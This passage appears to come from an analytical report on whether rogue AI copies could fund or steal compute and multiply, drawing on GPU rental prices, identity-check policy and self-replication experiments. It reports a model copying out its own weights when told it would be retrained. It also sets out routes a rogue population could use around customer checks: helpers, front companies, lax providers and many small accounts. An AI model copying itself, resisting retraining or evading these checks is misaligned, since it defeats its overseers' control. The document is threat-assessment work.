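| $300 | 5 | $200 | 1.8 | 65 |
| $300 | 1 | $440 | 0.82 | 29 |
| $1,500 | 50 | $170 | 2.1 | 76 |
| $1,500 | 5 | $440 | 0.82 | 29 |
| $1,500 | 1 | $1,640 | 0.22 | 8 |

A strict check achieves little if the provider then lets the account grow without limit. If an account costs $1,500 and runs 50 copies, that is only $30 per copy, half the amount in the base example. A low limit also achieves little if accounts are almost free, because the population can open more of them. This is a reason to doubt policies that concentrate on verifying customers but don't limit how much a newly verified customer can rent.

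The population that earns $2.50 an hour stops growing when *K* reaches $360, which would require each copy's share of the account cost to reach $220. If an account costs $300, a limit of one copy per account would stop the growth, but a limit of two would not. The population that earns $20 an hour would still grow if each copy's share were almost $13,000, far more than an ordinary identity check costs a customer.

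A waiting period would slow the more profitable population by a larger factor. If every new copy had to wait two weeks for a usable account, the $20 population would double about every four days instead of every eight hours, while the $2.50 population's doubling time would rise from 26 days to about 46. Raising *K* to $440, with no wait, would lengthen the $20 population's doubling time to only about 18 hours.

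The formula assumes that the copies can spread the cost of an account evenly, which is harder at the start. The first copy on a new account costs $440 and the next four cost $140 each. With a margin of 50 cents an hour, a single copy would need 37 days to save $440, but the average copy lasts 30 days. It could do better by first filling the spaces on its existing account, which would take 12 days of saving for each new copy, and then sharing the cost of the next account with the other copies.

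Copies that share an account can also disappear together. Under the earlier assumptions about random losses, five independent copies with a *ρ* of 1.8 have about a 5 per cent chance of eventually leaving no survivors. If the five share an account that the provider closes as a whole, and they start new copies in groups of five, the chance is 56 per cent, the same as for one copy. Putting many copies on each cheap account therefore helps average growth but leaves a small population vulnerable to a single decision by a provider.

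### Helpers, front companies and weak providers

Several commenters on Commerce's plans in 2021 thought identity checks would be useless against criminals clever enough to avoid them. ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports technological innovation, wrote in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that it agreed with the aim of the 2024 proposal but expected the proposal to be ineffective.

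Recent cases of alleged chip smuggling give some support to this view. Prosecutors say one group used a Florida company, Janford Realtor, to buy advanced chips and send them to China, with fake contracts that named customers in Malaysia and Thailand. The scheme allegedly ran from September 2023 to November 2025. The owners of ALX Solutions, a California company, allegedly set it up 20 days after the chips began to need a licence and exported them for almost three years. A third network allegedly used straw purchasers, who buy on behalf of others, to ship or try to ship at least $160 million worth of chips.

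All three relied on people and companies that sellers could identify. A check can confirm that a company exists and who owns it without revealing whom it is working for. Renting compute should also be easier to disguise than smuggling chips, since nothing has to cross a border. But investigators did eventually find these schemes. Morrison Foerster's list of warning signs includes customers with no history in the business and payments from companies with no apparent connection to the order. Checks that leave a record can help investigators even when they don't stop the first purchase.

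The copies would also have to pay their helpers. If a helper charged a tenth of what the copies earned, a copy earning $2.50 an hour would pay 25 cents, half its margin, and *ρ* would fall from 1.8 to 0.9. For copies earning $20 an hour, *ρ* would fall only from 65 to 58. A helper who holds the account could also demand more later.

A front company might make growth cheaper, despite its higher setup cost, if it looked respectable enough to persuade a provider to raise its limits. Suppose it cost $2,000 to set up but could run 50 copies. That would be $40 per copy, compared with $60 per copy on a $300 account that holds five. Providers could reduce this advantage by asking harder questions each time a customer wanted more compute, instead of relying on the check they made at signup.

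A single provider that doesn't check identity could undermine careful checks everywhere else. If accounts there were free, *K* would be $140. The *ρ* of the $2.50 population would rise to 2.6, and the population would double in 13 days instead of 26. It could also pay about 30 cents an hour more in rent before it stopped growing.

But the population could grow only as large as that provider's spare capacity, unless it found similar providers. If the provider had 1,000 suitable chips to rent and each copy needed one, the population would stop at 1,000 copies, all dependent on the same company. This is less alarming than 100,000 copies spread around the world, though the population might save enough money there to pay for access to other providers.

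Governments can put pressure on small providers in other countries by controlling chip exports. Most of the best AI chips come from a few suppliers, and the November rule already makes exporters ask how foreign data centres check their customers. A future rule could allow chip sales only to providers that check every customer, regardless of nationality or how little the customer rents. This would not affect gaming chips already in people's homes, and many countries would probably object to the US government deciding who may use their computers.

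Strict checks would also burden many people who have done nothing wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that its proposal would raise costs for at least some providers, and most commenters wanted it to weigh these costs against the benefits. Some warned that foreign customers might move to companies outside the United States if Commerce could restrict their accounts. If they did, American checks would cover less of the market. Providers would also hold large collections of names, addresses and payment details, which hackers would have good reason to steal.

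Identity checks would cost large companies little per copy. A company that spends $300 on verification and runs 1,000 copies on the account pays 30 cents a copy. A rogue population would pay far more per copy, so in this respect identity checks are better targeted than most of the other frictions. The checks would most hurt students, hobbyists and small businesses, who may run only one copy and may be in countries where suitable documents are hard to get.

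A provider could spare many of them by checking identity only when a customer wanted more than a small allowance. But a population spread across many small accounts would never trigger the check. If unverified accounts cost $10 each and could run one copy, *K* would be $150 and *ρ* would be 2.4, higher than in the base example. The allowance would have to be too small to run even one copy full time, as OpenAI's was for new API customers in 2025. That would be enough for a student's experiments, but a copy would have to divide its work among several accounts to keep going, and *L* would be less than one. With a $100 monthly cap, a copy that spent $1,440 would need 15 accounts, which would cost $150. Its *K* would be $290 and its *ρ* about 1.2, so the population would still grow, though more slowly, unless opening an account cost more than about $15.

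## Scarce compute and its price

A provider can accept an AI's money and documents but have no chips to rent. The base example assumes that a population can rent as many chips as it can pay for, at a steady $2 an hour. Neither assumption held for much of 2026.

### What an hour of a chip costs

The price of renting an H100 fell for about two years. It averaged $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and was down to $2.79 by July 2025. Customers who signed up for a year paid less, about $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Most people in the industry expected prices to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, became common.

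Instead, demand for AI agents and open-weight models rose faster than supply. The one-year price reached $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In May, Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that Blackwell rents had doubled since February and that H100 rents had risen 63 per cent in a month. By October, rents were up since January by 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). Part of the H100's earlier jump therefore probably didn't last. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year.

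Rental prices for the same chip vary at any given time. In mid-October, H100 rentals from smaller cloud companies averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two measures cover different sellers, and the average gives more weight to large rentals. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, found on-demand prices from about $2 to just over $12 an hour, with the big cloud companies at the top.

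The table applies some of these prices to the two 30-day examples. It assumes that each copy needs a whole H100 and has no other running costs.

| Price per hour | What it pays for | *ρ* if a copy earns $2.50 | *ρ* if a copy earns $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contract, October 2025 | 2.9 | 66 |
| $2.00 | Base example | 1.8 | 65 |
| $2.25 | Base example plus 12.5% | 0.9 | 64 |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 | 0.54 | 64 |
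| $2.74 | Average rental, October 2026 | 0 | 62 |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, October 2026 | 0 | 59 |
| $12.29 | Among the dearest on-demand offers, 2026 | 0 | 28 |

If the hourly price of a chip rises 11 per cent, from $2 to about $2.22, the population of the copy that earns $2.50 stops growing. At $2.25 the copy's margin is halved and its population shrinks. SemiAnalysis saw the one-year price rise by 15 to 20 per cent in about three weeks of February 2026, which would have been enough to stop growth. At October's average price the copy would lose 24 cents an hour, and it would have to earn $3.02 before its population could grow. It could avoid this if several copies can share a chip. Of these changes, only sharing a chip would make much difference to the copy that earns $20.

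Earnings can also fall while rents rise. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that prices for AI users fell this year while GPU rents climbed. If a copy's clients expected to benefit from cheaper AI, its margin would shrink because it would earn less and pay more rent.

### The fall in November

Multi-year rental prices for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips then fell by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). One cause was the new American export rule, which left a temporary surplus of chips in the United States. The rule makes sellers check some customers more closely, and it may have made compute cheaper for the rest. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres also reduced AI companies' demand for chips.

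Customers who rent by the hour gained less. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports that the on-demand price of a B200 fell by 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November and then recovered slightly. SpaceX, which rents out AI data centres, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 per cent, but they still cost $10 to $12 an hour each (Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*). A Blackwell chip does more work than an H100, but probably not enough to make that price a bargain.

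It isn't clear how far compute rents have fallen. Three companies that publish price indexes called rents relatively stable in early December, according to 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. But their data come mostly from smaller cloud providers, and no index records the market's many private deals.

### Small rentals and large blocks

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into three parts. Rentals of less than three months mostly use leftover capacity. Contracts of three months to about three years serve start-ups and smaller AI developers. Contracts of four or five years are mainly for the leading AI companies, which take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time. Fifty megawatts powers about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

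A young population of AIs would start with whatever compute other customers had left over. Providers of on-demand chips usually set a fixed price and rarely change it, so when demand rises the chips sell out before the price goes up. From February to April 2026, SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out. Customers held on to the chips they had rented, and some sublet part of them.

In such a market, a population of copies could be profitable and still shrink. Suppose its copies last 30 days on average and it can't rent any chips to run replacements. The population halves every 21 days, and after three months only about 50 of every 1,000 copies are left, with a growing amount of money they can't spend. This is the extreme case, since a buyer who wanted one chip at a time would probably have found a few.

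Interruptible rentals can cost less than $2 an hour because the provider may take the chip back at short notice. At $1.80, a copy earning $2.50 an hour would have a margin of 70 cents an hour. If interruptions ended copies, each copy would have to last 12 days on average for the population to grow. A copy that saved its work could restart on another chip if one was free. The discount also tends to disappear in a shortage. In early 2026, customers were competing for interruptible B200s from Amazon at $14 an hour.

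Long contracts are cheaper but require cash up front. Customers typically pay a quarter of the rent in advance, which is about $5,100 per chip for a year at $2.35 an hour. A copy with a margin of 50 cents an hour would need 14 months to save that much, while a copy earning $20 an hour would need 12 days. The higher-earning copy might still lose the money if the provider closed its account.

Customers who commit to long contracts can pay much less for compute. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported that data centres received about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months, and $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Customers on short contracts were paying two to four times as much. Some of this gap may reflect when the customers signed and what chips they got. Even so, the 20 per cent surcharge for rogue AIs in the earlier example looks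 modest.

In late November, SpaceX was trying to rent out a block of 50,000 H200s, half as many chips as 100,000 copies would need if each ran on its own H100. SpaceX wanted about $5 an hour per chip, or more than $2 billion a year for the block. Few customers could pay that, and SpaceX would presumably want to know who was renting the chips.

Independent AI copies can run on separate machines in different countries, whereas training a large model requires thousands of chips wired closely together. The copies could therefore rent 100,000 chips in small lots instead of negotiating for a block. But they would pay retail prices, and they would have to find that many spare chips.

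### Who has the world's compute

Researchers compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one H100. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take a few months to install, only 12 to 16 million were running. The stock had tripled during the year, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. If that is right, 36 to 48 million will be running by the end of 2026. The calculations below use 40 million.

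Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. They use some of it themselves and rent out the rest. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five leading AI developers were together using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or between 38 and 51 per cent of the compute that was running.

These developers have also reserved a lot of future capacity. Anthropic alone has committed up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's compute through 2029, as Sen reports. Nobody publishes the share of the world's compute that a new customer could rent tomorrow. It is probably small, because most capacity goes to customers with long private contracts.

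### How many copies would move the price

Renting one chip has no effect on the market, but a buyer who wants a million has to get other customers to give theirs up, because the number of chips is more or less fixed in the short run. How far the price has to rise depends on how easily those customers can do without them.

If a 10 per cent rise in rents makes other customers rent 5 per cent less, an 11 per cent rise, enough to stop the $2.50 population, would free about 5.6 per cent of the chips. That would be 2.2 million H100-equivalents if all 40 million were open to bidding.

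But a newcomer can't bid for most of them. If only 2 per cent of the stock is available for short rentals, it can bid for 800,000 H100-equivalents, and 5.6 per cent of that is 44,000. The price would start to rise well before then, as about 4,000 copies would raise short-term rents by 1 per cent and lower *ρ* from 1.8 to 1.73.

Both the 2 per cent and the response to prices are guesses, but the price rise of early 2026 offers a rough check. GPU rents had risen about 30 per cent by May, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. At the growth rates it gives, the two companies' share of running compute would have risen by about 2 percentage points over those months. If rents rise in proportion to the share taken, an 11 per cent rise would require taking about 0.8 per cent of the stock, or roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Other customers' demand was growing too, so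 the two companies may have caused less of the increase, and an 11 per cent rise might require more than 300,000.

| Basis of the estimate | Copies that would raise rents by 11% if each needs one H100 | If each needs eight |
|---|---|---|
| All running compute is open to bidding | 2.2 million | 280,000 |
| Price rise of early 2026 | 300,000 | 39,000 |
| Only 2% of compute is open to bidding | 44,000 | 5,600 |

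The estimates vary widely, but a population of a few hundred copies is far below all of them, so it would be affected by shortages but wouldn't cause them. Ånestrand's 100,000 AIs would exceed the lowest estimate if each needed one chip, and two of the three if each needed eight. They could raise their own rent enough to stop a population with thin profit margins from growing.

The copies that earn $20 an hour could keep bidding until rents approached $19.72. If other customers responded to prices as assumed above, the copies could take about two-thirds of whatever market was open to them. That assumption fails because a company running a similar model could earn at least as much from a chip as a rogue AI could, and would not give it up at $10.

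### Limits on speed and limits on size

A compute shortage can either delay or limit the growth of a population of AI copies. If the population has to wait three months for a data centre to open, it can start growing again afterwards, but if it already has every chip it can get, it has to wait for manufacturers to make more.

Delivery times mostly affect how fast the loop can run. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis. Silicon Data (2026), which sells tools for assessing data centres, argues that power and cooling now restrict the growth of AI infrastructure more than the supply of chips does. Analysts at S&P Global Energy estimate that the world will need over 60 gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the GPU servers they expect manufacturers to ship. A shortage of data centres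 can therefore leave some chips unsold while those already running stay expensive.

Local opposition to data centres could do the same. It was an issue in November's American elections, and Phillips expects the resulting restrictions to make AI more costly to provide. A growing number of Democrats in Congress want to limit where companies can build, or to pause construction. If companies built elsewhere, the world's supply of compute would grow more slowly but eventually reach about the same level. Only a lasting halt in many countries would stop it from growing.

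A population can grow much faster than the stock of compute only while it is small. Suppose a population can get at most 0.1 per cent of running compute, which is 40,000 H100s, and that each copy needs one. Starting from 100 copies, the $2.50 population would reach this ceiling in about seven and a half months if rents stayed at $2. The $20 population, doubling every 27 hours, would take ten days. After that, both could grow only as fast as the stock, which will double about every seven and a half months if it keeps tripling every year.

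The biggest AI companies may leave a smaller share of the world's compute for everyone else. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the total. They quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, and hold about 80 per cent within five years. Everyone else would still have about 60 times as much compute as at the start. Epoch AI doubts that the total could grow so fast for so long without a transformation of the economy, so it would probably grow more slowly.

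### Keeping rogue AIs out of the supply

In the online discussion of Segerie's test in 2024, one commenter argued that the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the GPU supply. He didn't claim that they could get even 5 per cent of it, and he expected their access to worsen as manufacturers and governments took more care over who received the best chips. But he thought it would be very hard to cut them off completely, because small companies and private owners around the world hold so many chips. Another commenter thought that paying for compute would be one of the easier steps to block.

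The ownership figures support the first half of his argument. If the five largest owners agreed on strict checks, those checks would cover about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. It would be hard to rent large blocks of compute from other owners without attracting questions.

By the same figures, the remaining 29 per cent is more than 11 million H100-equivalents, and 1 per cent of that would run over 100,000 copies at one H100 each. An exclusion that covered almost all compute could still leave enough for a population of copies that most people would find alarming. Gaming and workstation chips add to this supply, but they can get expensive too. Rents for one of Nvidia's workstation chips rose by about 65 per cent between January and October 2026.

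Whether the position of rogue AIs would worsen, as he expects, depends on the measure. If they were confined to 40,000 chips while the world's stock tripled each year, their share of the world's compute would fall from 0.1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent in two years. They would be much weaker relative to the companies' AIs, but there would be no fewer copies of them.

A collapse in AI investment might make it easier for AIs to rent compute. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes start-ups that committed to more compute than they could use. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59 per cent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy, according to NOWnews. A start-up trying to recover its losses may also ask customers fewer questions than a large cloud company would. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* forecasts that supply will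 catch up with demand around 2028, after which rents on older chips could fall towards the cost of operating them.

If rents fell to $1 and the copy still earned $2.50, its *ρ* would rise from 1.8 to 5.4. But rents would probably fall that far only if people were paying less for what AI produces. If earnings also dropped by $1, *ρ* would return to 1.8. A crash would most benefit AIs with savings or with income from outside the market for AI labour, such as fraud. They would still have to compete with other buyers for the cheap compute. Anthropic, for example, recently took over some of SpaceX's surplus compute, presumably at a good price, as 世界新聞網 reports.

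More efficient models would help a rogue population even without a crash. If each copy needed half as much hardware every year, the fixed pool of 40,000 chips would hold 160,000 copies after two years, even if the pool's share of the world's compute had fallen to a tenth of what it was. Restrictions on chips would have to tighten every year to keep the number of copies from growing.

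## From compute to a working copy

To turn a rented chip into a working copy, something has to install a model on it, or connect an agent to a model running elsewhere, and then start the agent. A copy of a rogue model needs its own weights and enough hardware to run them, while a copy of a rogue agent can be little more than a few pages of text and a paid account.

### Copies with their own weights

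A model that runs on its own weights needs an inference server, a program that loads the weights into memory and answers requests. A second program, the agent's harness, sends requests to the server and carries out the actions the model chooses.

Memory usually determines how much hardware this takes. Developers normally store each parameter of a model in two bytes, but they can compress it to one byte or half a byte to save space, usually with some loss of quality. At one byte each, 122 billion parameters take up about 122 gigabytes (GB), more than the 80 GB of memory on one H100. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) therefore used two H100s to run Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model whose files came to about 119 GB. The Palisade Research results mentioned earlier come from this paper.

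Like many recent models, Qwen3.5-122B uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 10 billion in this case. This makes it faster, but the server still has to keep all 122 billion in memory because the next token may need different ones.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a more recent open-weight model, needs about 300 GB of memory to hold most of its parameters, even at half a byte each, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer's $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s*. That requires at least four H100s. The lawyer ran the model on twelve old graphics cards, which produced up to 184 tokens per second when writing code.

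The table compares several models, with costs at the base example's $2 per chip-hour.

| What runs | Size of the files | Hardware | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that calls an API | about 50 KB | a small server | API fees plus a little rent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 to 54 GB | one A100 | $2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | about 119 GB | two H100s | $4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about 300 GB | at least four H100s | $8 |
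| GLM-5.2 | over 1,000 GB | at least 13 H100s | $26 |

If the other numbers in the base example stayed the same, a single copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have to earn about $8.28 an hour before the population could grow. But one server can answer several requests at once, so several copies can share its weights. Four copies sharing four chips would cost $2 an hour each, as the base example assumes. The first copy would still have to pay for the whole server until the others found work.

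Small models can run on cheap machines. Tom's Hardware's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* describes a hobbyist who ran Qwen3.6-27B at about 24 tokens per second on parts that cost $1,042, not counting memory, storage or a case. A population could save on rent by buying machines like this, but it would need a person to assemble them, plug them in and pay for the electricity.

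The weights also have to reach the new machine. Sending 119 GB takes about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is common in data centres, and more than a day over a home connection that uploads at 10 megabits per second. An open-weight model can avoid the slow upload by downloading its weights from a public website. In some of Palisade's runs, agents worked this out for themselves and downloaded the files from Hugging Face. A leaked model could do this only if somebody had published its weights.

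In Palisade's tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. In the earlier example, a new copy needed two days before it earned anything, so installation would be only a small part of the delay. Finding work and setting up a way to get paid would probably take most of that time.

### Copies made of text

OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, lets people run an AI agent that remembers things and works for long periods. Each agent has a small set of text files that distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents, containing its name, personality, instructions and memories. These files total about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the size of Qwen3.5-122B's files. An agent that has kept a long history might need a megabyte. Anyone can download the rest of the program for free.

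Such an agent can copy itself by installing its program and text files on a small server, which current models can do easily. An owner could ask her agent to make a second one while she slept, and the agent could do so using her cloud account. This isn't alarming if she checks the result in the morning, but if she forgets, the new agent will keep running for as long as her account is paid.

The small server costs very little, and some hosting companies offer one free. The expensive part is the model, which the agent has to pay for through an API for as long as it runs. The agent also needs the provider's permission and is subject to the spending caps and rate limits described earlier. A rogue model with its own weights needs nothing from a model provider, but it has to find far more hardware.

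A text-file agent can switch providers if it loses an account. It could even rent a chip and run an open-weight model, but it would then need as much hardware as any other copy of that model. Its personality and plans would survive the switch, though it might become less capable.

Text files are also easy to change. Each copy can edit its instructions, and many edits will leave it working, whereas random changes to a model's weights would usually damage it. Copies whose instructions help them earn money or find servers will leave more descendants, so a population could become better at spreading without anyone improving the underlying model. It could also become more inclined to spread, since agents that make no copies leave no descendants.

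Zhou and Freeman found some evidence that inherited notes can help. They had a 9-billion-parameter model pass notes about its successes and failures to later generations. According to the Czech-language report *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* from Centrum.cz, its success rate at getting a model running rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones. The experiment tested technical set-up, and nobody has shown a similar improvement in earnings.

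### Tests of the separate steps

The most systematic tests come from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues there published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering getting resources, taking a model's weights, installing copies on new machines and keeping them running. They concluded that the models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the steps and were improving rapidly.

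Models did well at getting compute, for example by navigating a cloud company's website. They did worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. One of the harder tasks asked an agent to create a copy on another machine, and that copy had to be able to copy itself too.

For 15 of the 20 types of task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This measure is generous, because if the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded only 7 per cent of the time would meet it. Ten attempts may be practical when a failure wastes a few minutes of computing, but not when each failure loses an account.

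Air and colleagues report that models' success rate on UK AISI's simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. A model that succeeds at 60 per cent of separate tasks may still rarely complete the whole process. If the process required five steps and the model had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would finish about 8 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it would finish about 59 per cent of the time, so a moderate improvement at each step can make a large difference to the overall success rate. UK AISI also warns that passing every component task would not guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish.

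The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously in these evaluations, but models have tried in experiments designed to provoke this. In one that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it did so in 0.5 per cent. A population could start even if no model tried to replicate on its own, because a person can tell an agent to copy itself.

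### Palisade's test of the whole process

Palisade Research ran tests in which an agent had to break into a second computer, install a model there and get it to answer requests. The second computer ran a website with one deliberate security flaw and no additional defences, and the agent's instructions included its address.

In the results mentioned earlier, Air and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 6 per cent with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These figures leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72 per cent of its runs.

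Neither model copied itself. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers, so the researchers gave the agents the files for Qwen3.5-122B to install instead. To copy itself, Claude would first have had to steal its weights. The Qwen models did install their own weights, but succeeded less often.

The results for each stage are more useful than the overall rates for assessing the commercial loop, because a paying customer doesn't need to break into a machine. The relevant rate is how often an agent that already controls a machine can get a model working on it.

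| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the machine | Left a working model | Success once in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 | 57% |

Opus 4 broke in every time, so almost all of the improvement since then came from installation. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights to the new machine. Opus 4.5 usually moved them and started the server, but the copied model rarely answered. Opus 4.6 solved most of these problems, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Runs that got past the break-in typically failed because a transfer took too long or the agent ran out of room for its working notes. Better software might fix both problems.

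For an AI that can pay for its compute, installation is probably no longer one of the main obstacles. A customer who fails to install a model usually still has the account and the machine and can try again, so the failure wastes only an hour or so of rent, which would hardly affect *ρ*. If each failure instead wasted the full $200 in the base example, a working copy would cost about $350 at Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 57 per cent, and *ρ* would fall from 1.8 to 1.03, barely enough for growth.

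A copy also has to be able to make more copies. In tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the first copy succeeded in 9 per cent of its attempts to install another, and the next generation in 6 per cent. The chain that reached four countries, which used Qwen3.6-27B, made three new copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It started from a single prompt and ran without human intervention until the researchers stopped it. One successful chain shows that this is possible, but not how often other attempts would fail.

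Palisade counted a copy as working if it answered requests, whether or not it had any way to earn money.

### Stolen compute in place of money

A population of AI copies that steals its compute could grow without earning anything. CleverHans Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has described an AI worm that runs an open-weight model on its victims' machines. Those with GPUs run the model for simpler agents on nearby devices that couldn't run it.

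For a population like this, the replacement ratio depends on how many suitable machines a copy can find, how often its takeover attempts succeed and how long the copy lasts. If a copy found one suitable machine every ten days and its attempts succeeded a third of the time, which was Qwen3.6-27B's overall success rate, it would have to last 30 days on average to replace itself. If it found a machine every day, it would need to last only three days.

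Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck, but they didn't test this. The target needs a GPU with enough memory, an internet connection and a flaw the model can exploit. Only a small fraction of internet servers have suitable GPUs, and real servers usually have more defences than Palisade's test servers. A flaw in a website also rarely gives an intruder control of the whole machine as directly as it did in these tests.

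Model size is another obstacle. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. One thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate this way because it needs so much hardware. Large transfers are less conspicuous at companies that work with AI models every day, which are also the companies most likely to own good GPUs.

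Palisade's simulation, which reached 13,000 copies in twelve hours, left out most of these difficulties. If each copy ran Qwen3.5-122B, the 13,000 copies would occupy 26,000 H100s. After about 21 hours at the same growth rate, the copies would need all of the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents running in the world. After 24 hours there would be 169 million copies, which would need more than eight times that many chips.

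If every copy spent an extra day finding each new machine, the population would take about two weeks to reach 13,000 instead of twelve hours, even if every attack worked and nobody shut down any copies. The simulation is therefore best read as an estimate of how fast the copying itself could go, without the search for targets.

### Two million television boxes

Thieves could avoid the shortage of vulnerable GPUs by using cheaper devices, which are plentiful and often badly protected. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android television boxes, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. Security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps that owners can't fix flaws found in many such devices and have to throw them away.

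To test whether devices like these could run a useful model, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 boxes for about $55 each and used them to run Gemma 4 26B, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held two of its layers (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules*, 2026). Every token had to pass through all 15 boxes in turn, and together they produced 0.39 tokens per second.

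In a separate test, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, including Apple computers, a small hobbyist board and a Google AI chip. A botnet usually works only on devices its makers have prepared for, so an AI that could adapt to unfamiliar devices might reach more machines. On slow hardware, according to Centrum.cz, getting a model running took 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one.

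A botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices, could host about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model at 15 devices per copy. That is more than the 100,000 rogue AIs in Ånestrand's forecast. But Anthropic estimates that all the copies together would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, according to Centrum.cz.

Renting 40 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $80 an hour. Divided among 133,000 copies, that is about 0.06 cents per copy per hour, or $5 a year. A thief who hijacked two million devices for their computing power would save less than it costs to rent a few racks of servers.

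Each copy would write about 1,400 tokens an hour, or roughly 1,000 words. A long programming job can use a million tokens, which a single copy would need a month to write, plus time to read the client's files. Adding copies wouldn't speed the job up much, because an agent usually has to see the result of one step before it can start the next. A pair of used graphics cards, which sells for about $437, can run the same model at more than 70 tokens per second, as fast as 180 of these copies combined, running on 2,700 television boxes.

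The copies would also be fragile. If each box were switched on and connected 95 per cent of the time, all 15 would be available together only 46 per cent of the time. A copy could keep spare boxes to replace any that dropped out, but then the botnet would host fewer copies.

The botnet might be better suited to spam or fraud, where the messages are short and don't depend on one another. A copy could write a 200-token message in under nine minutes, and the whole botnet could write more than 900,000 an hour. But a fraudster could generate as many on rented chips for about $80 an hour, so stolen boxes would offer little advantage unless the fraudster couldn't rent.

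Criminals already make money from hijacked devices in ways that need hardly any computing power. They can route other people's internet traffic through Kimwolf-type boxes, often without the owners' knowledge, or use a botnet to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. An AI that controlled a botnet could sell these services and rent suitable chips with the income. It would then be earning money to pay for compute again, while competing with human criminals and facing internet providers trying to clean up its devices.

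The experiments didn't produce a population of this kind because GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, was far too large for the devices. Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success because the simulated devices were unprotected. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the tests showed no self-replication, hacking or agency.

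Other experts found the forecast more plausible than the demonstration. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Bonifacic he would have expected to start worrying around summer 2027, but that Anthropic might know better. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s and botnets more recently, also expects self-replicating models to appear. He thinks they will mostly do what botnets do now, with AI taking over the work of adapting the software to each new device.

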